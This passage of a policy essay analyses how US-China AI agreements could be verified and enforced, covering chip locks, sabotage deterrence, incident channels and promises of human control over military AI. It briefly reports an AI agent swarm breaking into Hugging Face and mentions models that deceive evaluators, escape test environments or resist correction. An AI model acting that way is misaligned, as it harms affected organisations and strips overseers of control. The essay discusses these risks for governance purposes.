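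A state that leaves the agreement still has the chips, and may be able to break the lock. Suppose its engineers need three months to find a method and can then unlock 1,000 chips a day. They would have 10,000 working chips ten days after finding one. The lock would have added about three months to the breakout time, which might be enough time for other responses, but it would not have compelled the state to do anything. The delay would be shorter if the state had begun looking for a method before it left, as a government planning to cheat would, using a few chips in a laboratory.

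Permits would not restrict ordinary chips without a lock, so both sides would first have to retrofit or retire most of their current stock. Locks seem most realistic for a small, jointly agreed share of new chips, because today's chips resist physical attack poorly and each government would be reluctant to give the other the power to shut down its economy.

### Resuming development

The injured state's most credible response is to restart the work it had stopped, because it needs nobody's permission and can begin as soon as its chips and staff are available. A state that wants this option has to preserve it, for instance by keeping a research team together and its data centres connected to power. The rival may see these preparations as a plan to cheat, so both sides would do well to declare them.

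Resuming work is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, but it may not restore much. If a cheat has worked secretly for five months and its rival then starts at the same speed, the rival stays five months behind. To catch up, it has to work faster than the cheat or receive compensation. A state with a large lead can absorb such a delay more easily than one that was level with its rival.

A worse problem arises if the technology is as dangerous as the agreement assumed. A government that stopped development because it feared losing control of AI would be threatening to take that risk itself by resuming, and the violator might not believe it. A limited response is more believable. For example, the injured state could carry out one training run as large as the illegal one and offer to stop again if the other side does. Under MIRI's draft, which assumes the danger is overwhelming, the coalition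 would stop the violator instead of resuming the race.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that does not depend on an agreement. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state should expect such an attempt to work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

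The threat of sabotage is somewhat credible, because large data centres are hard to hide and depend on exposed power and cooling equipment, and a saboteur needs only to delay the project. A government that feared permanent domination might well risk carrying it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making the threat more stable by having states explain in advance how they would escalate, and by keeping data centres away from cities.

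Critics doubt that rivals could agree on where the red line is. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a state can approach a dangerous AI capability through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. If the line is a fully automated AI research programme, a rival may notice too late that it has been crossed. A limit on computation is clearer, but it may forbid harmless work and becomes less useful as algorithms improve.

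Visibility is an equally serious problem. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that intelligence services would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if it were and 10 percent of the time if it were not. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is right is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 percent

A government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong in about seven cases out of ten. Inspections could improve these odds, but a state that expects sabotage has good reason to keep inspectors out, because they would learn where to strike. It may also scatter its chips or move them underground, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. MAIM therefore worsens the trade-off between transparency and security unless both governments accept limits on how they use what inspectors see.

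The third worry is escalation. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack, so it can wait if it is unsure. Sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes building its AI system, which gives a state reason to act early on weak evidence. A cyberattack that slows a training run might stay secret, but bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The target would have to decide within hours whether more attacks were coming. If a state did not believe its rival would take that risk, the threat of sabotage would not deter it.

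After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors lost access to them, and months later they could not account for the uranium. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rivals with nuclear weapons would face the same loss of information at much greater risk, so sabotage looks like a last resort for a government that has already found a breach and run out of time.

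## What the United States and China have exchanged so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed on any limit on AI development, so neither could punish the other for breaking one. They had promised to keep people in charge of certain military decisions, to hold talks about AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither government had announced a way to check these promises.

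### The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had been, while the United States treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

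Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point, and KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024) reports that China had never said this before.

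The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information on which a leader bases that decision. An AI system could still interpret radar data as an attack and recommend a response. A president who had only five minutes to approve that recommendation would arguably still be keeping the promise.

Neither side could check whether the other was keeping the promise. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and an inspector who understood them might learn how to disable them. But the lack of checks probably does little harm, because few leaders would want to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine anyway. Downs and colleagues would call such a promise shallow. It was still a small step forward with China, which had long resisted talks on nuclear arms.

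The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the two countries' AI agencies, attributes this mainly to the talks being run by diplomats and White House staff rather than by institutions with the expertise and authority to deal with advanced models. That may be right, though a new administration might have dropped its predecessor's project regardless of who ran it.

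### Beijing in May, Washington in September

The two governments gave different accounts of what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on AI in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from a research centre at Tsinghua University, also states that the leaders agreed to launch one. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue in May but did not formalise it.

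The talks moved forward on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York with He Lifeng, who leads China's economic negotiations. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Xi visited Washington a few days later, and this time the American and Chinese accounts were nearly the same. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same three. China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries' militaries would sign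 a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's account used "AI". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. Still, a government that wanted to hide an accident could argue that the system involved was not superintelligent.

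### When a government would use the incident channel

The September announcement gives no starting date for the channel and no explanation of which incidents count or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House text.

In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Developers in many countries use the platform, so American officials might have had reason to warn China. But they could also have decided that the attack was a matter for the two companies and did not threaten China's national security. Either decision would be consistent with what the governments have published.

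Even with a clear definition, a government would have to want to report. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost it 2 in embarrassment and lost secrecy. If it stays silent and the rival finds out anyway, the rival may take the accident for a deliberate attack, which would cost it 20. With a probability *q* that the rival finds out, reporting is the better choice if

20*q* > 2

or if *q* is above 10 percent. A government should therefore report an AI agent that has escaped into the rival's networks, because the rival will probably notice it. It has little reason to report a near miss inside one of its own laboratories, where *q* may be close to zero. The channel is therefore more likely to prevent a misunderstanding than to reveal how dangerous each side's systems are becoming.

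Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that even a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. But a channel helps only if the other side answers, and Weisiger's account of the existing hotline suggests that China sometimes chooses not to.

### Exchanging ways of testing models

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and added that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

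The part about testing was an American expectation, not a joint commitment. It may also be hard to fulfil, because the two governments mostly test for different things. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for judging how much a model could help with cyberattacks. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, but they can refuse. China requires developers to register most new public models with the government and pass tests. As Chan explains in *China is scared of AI*, these rules are aimed mainly at social and political risks, such as fake videos of leaders or answers about Taiwan that the government considers wrong.

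Chinese guidance has moved closer to American concerns. According to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express, the latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is guidance, and it does not give outside evaluators a right to continuing access while a company trains a model. American companies are not required to give that access either. Scott Singer told ThePrint that the Chinese side has questioned whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

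Asia Society identifies another obstacle, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can only make recommendations. China has no agency with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. Testing experts therefore cannot commit their governments, which leaves that decision to officials who often cannot judge the tests.

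The same analysis suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, since neither country wants third parties to obtain such weapons. The American nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. But it does so in a Top Secret environment, and Bucknall and colleagues' warning that evaluations can expose secrets is especially relevant here. Instead of sharing test questions, the two sides could more safely compare procedures, such as how many attempts testers make and whether they test a model before or after its safeguards are in place.

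### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

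The Chinese account is much less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's remark is an appeal to Trump and does not mention military operations. The two accounts are compatible, but China could easily deny having accepted Bessent's version. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua used that phrase in the remarks quoted elsewhere, so it is weak evidence of a separate commitment.

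Bessent's version could go much further than the 2024 promise. Armed forces already have reasons to automate missile defence, drone swarms and cyber operations, where waiting for a person can mean losing. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person has to do, such as whether it is enough for an officer to approve a plan in the morning and let software choose 500 targets in the afternoon.

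It is also unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November was a separate meeting. The Associated Press report on China's September statement described a dialogue specifically on AI. The Korea Times thought the White House meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where AI was on the agenda along with tariffs, farm purchases and oil shipments.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The US State Department announced that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not confirmed this by 12 November, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), published later that month, lists China among the countries taking part.

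### What each promise asks and allows

| Commitment | Could the other side see a breach? | What does each side owe in return? | Agreed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Almost certainly not in peacetime | The same promise | None announced |
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (September 2026) | Yes, if a government stops attending | Attendance | None needed |
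| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Only if it learns of an unreported incident in some other way | Presumably, reports of its own incidents | None announced |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026, an American expectation) | Yes if nothing arrives, but not if the other side leaves out what matters | Presumably, comparable information | None announced |
| People take part in major military decisions (November 2026, in the American account) | Rarely, and perhaps only after an attack | The same promise | None announced |

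The dialogue is the easiest of these commitments to verify, but it restrains neither side. A breach of the promise on military decisions, which could restrain both sides a good deal, would be very hard to detect.

The third column also shows how little reciprocity there is so far. Both sides have made the same promises, but neither has made its conduct depend on the other's. The published texts do not specify what the United States would do if China stopped reporting incidents, such as stopping too, complaining, or delaying a tariff cut. Promises this minor may not need a planned response, and the channel resembles the low-risk early steps of GRIT. But the two governments have not published a plan for riskier steps to follow.

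The AI talks' connection to trade may help hold them together. Bessent leads them for the United States because they grew out of the trade negotiations, although the Treasury does not normally have a major role in AI policy. This gives the talks a powerful sponsor with regular access to his Chinese counterpart. It also exposes them to trade disputes, and in September the two governments extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027.

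### Chip controls and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, the kind of access at issue in the Megaspeed case. Bessent said after the summit that remote access "has been curtailed", and that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could obtain with a licence.

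The governments also disagree over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can send a rival's model many questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, without obtaining the rival model's weights. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to do this. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among them. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

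Distillation would be hard to cover in an agreement, because each question sent to a model looks much like ordinary use of a commercial service. The American companies could look for suspicious patterns in their own records, but to convince anyone else they would have to reveal customers' data and their detection methods. The same problem arose in the dispute over Russia's cruise missile.

China can retaliate by restricting exports. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. ABC News reports that this cut supplies to the United States and other countries. In May 2026 the White House announced that China would address American concerns about shortages, and in September the two sides were still working on them. China could also threaten new restrictions if the United States broke a promise on AI, though both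 countries have so far used such measures only in trade disputes.

### Does pressure help or hurt?

Supporters of the pressure can argue that it gets China to negotiate. In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be any talks with China on AI if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On this view, a lead protected by chip controls gives China a reason to negotiate and the United States something to offer. The November rule could add to that offer, since Washington could reopen access to rented computing power in return for Chinese restraint.

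Asia Times (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They also thought new curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Xi had criticised American export controls as "small yard, high fences" in Lima, at the same meeting that produced the nuclear promise.

Each side can therefore take the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, which encourages both to keep up the pressure. The evidence so far does not settle who is right. China joined the talks while the controls were in force, but it has made no concession there that limits its AI development. Chinese companies have also ordered few H200s. Bessent himself attributes this to their efforts to build their own chips, though he thinks they are probably many years behind.

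Both views could be partly right, because leverage can work now and still weaken over time. Suppose renting foreign computing power is worth 10 units a year to China, and China's own industry replaces a quarter of the remaining value each year. An American offer to restore access would then be worth 10 units a year today but about 4 in three years. Stricter controls would probably speed up this replacement. They would also shift Chinese computing away from Western-designed chips in foreign data centres and towards chips made and used entirely in China, which inspectors would find hardest to count.

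The controls may slow dangerous work in China but also weaken its main reason to accept limits, which is concern about runaway self-improvement by AI. Chan argues that Chinese developers see such self-improvement as a distant prospect, partly because they have limited computing power and are progressing more slowly. Chinese policymakers seem to agree.

Pressure can produce a bargain only if the other side is told what would ease it. In his remarks after Shenzhen, Bessent presented the chip restrictions as part of keeping the American lead and named no Chinese step on AI safety that would ease them. He insisted that the promise on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Separating the promise from the chip restrictions protects it from the dispute over them, but also means that China gains no chips by restraining itself. Until Washington links the two, Beijing has good reason to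 see the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back whatever China does.

### Slowing down and setting rules for others

Neither government wants to slow AI development. Before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China's position was the same. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American policy organisation, reports that Trump has called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he has dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax".

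Chinese officials talk more about safety but also reject a slowdown. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Chinese state media had joined his foreign ministry in attacking Amodei's proposal for slower development, calling it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, so Beijing understandably suspected that the proposal was meant to keep China behind.

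The United States fears losing its lead in AI, and China fears being kept in second place. A limit that preserved the present gap would therefore not reassure China, even if both countries could verify it perfectly.

"Human control" is easier for the United States and China to agree on, partly because it can mean different things. American researchers usually mean preventing a system from resisting correction or escaping. A Chinese official may also mean preventing chatbots from setting off social unrest. This ambiguity helps leaders sign a statement but leaves a verifier with nothing to measure.

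Each government seems to want to spread its own approach to AI rules to the rest of the world. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI rules and then "roll those out to the world". China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, by its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. Countries that have adopted one side's standards may later find it harder to accept inspectors or tests that follow the other's.

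### Proposals from employees and researchers

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. They want the option of slowing down to be available to governments, even if governments choose not to use it yet. Amodo Design, which builds verification technology and so has a stake in such work, presents these tools as a way for the United States and China to slow down together.

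The "pacing the frontier" letter came from employees of American companies and addressed the American government, but a joint slowdown would also require Beijing to find the same tools credible.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, takes up that part of the problem. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It draws on earlier cases of cooperation and discusses how to turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that somebody can check. An example of such a claim is "no training run at this site exceeded 10^26 operations", whereas "AI remains under human control" is too broad. To make the Shenzhen promise easier to check, each side could claim, for example, that a named type of missile launcher cannot fire until two people have turned their keys. Each could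 then demonstrate the mechanism without revealing the rest of its command system.

Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These appear to correspond roughly to other researchers' proposals to have people examine records and sites, to produce technical evidence that a computation was what its owner declared, and to build safeguards into chips and data centres.

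The paper cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. It also discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods in a way that both would trust. This discussion may be the most useful part for China, which has had little involvement in the technical pilots so far.

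Talks between experts do not bind governments, but expert advice can help prepare for official cooperation. Before the Beijing summit, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* endorsed Chan's suggestion that the two sides open official channels on AI risks, develop non-binding safety guidelines and share limited information about incidents. The governments have since agreed to an official dialogue and an incident channel, though not necessarily because of this advice. Verification would require much more of them than either step, because somebody with authority over the companies, the armed forces and the intelligence services would have to let foreigners check what these organizations do.
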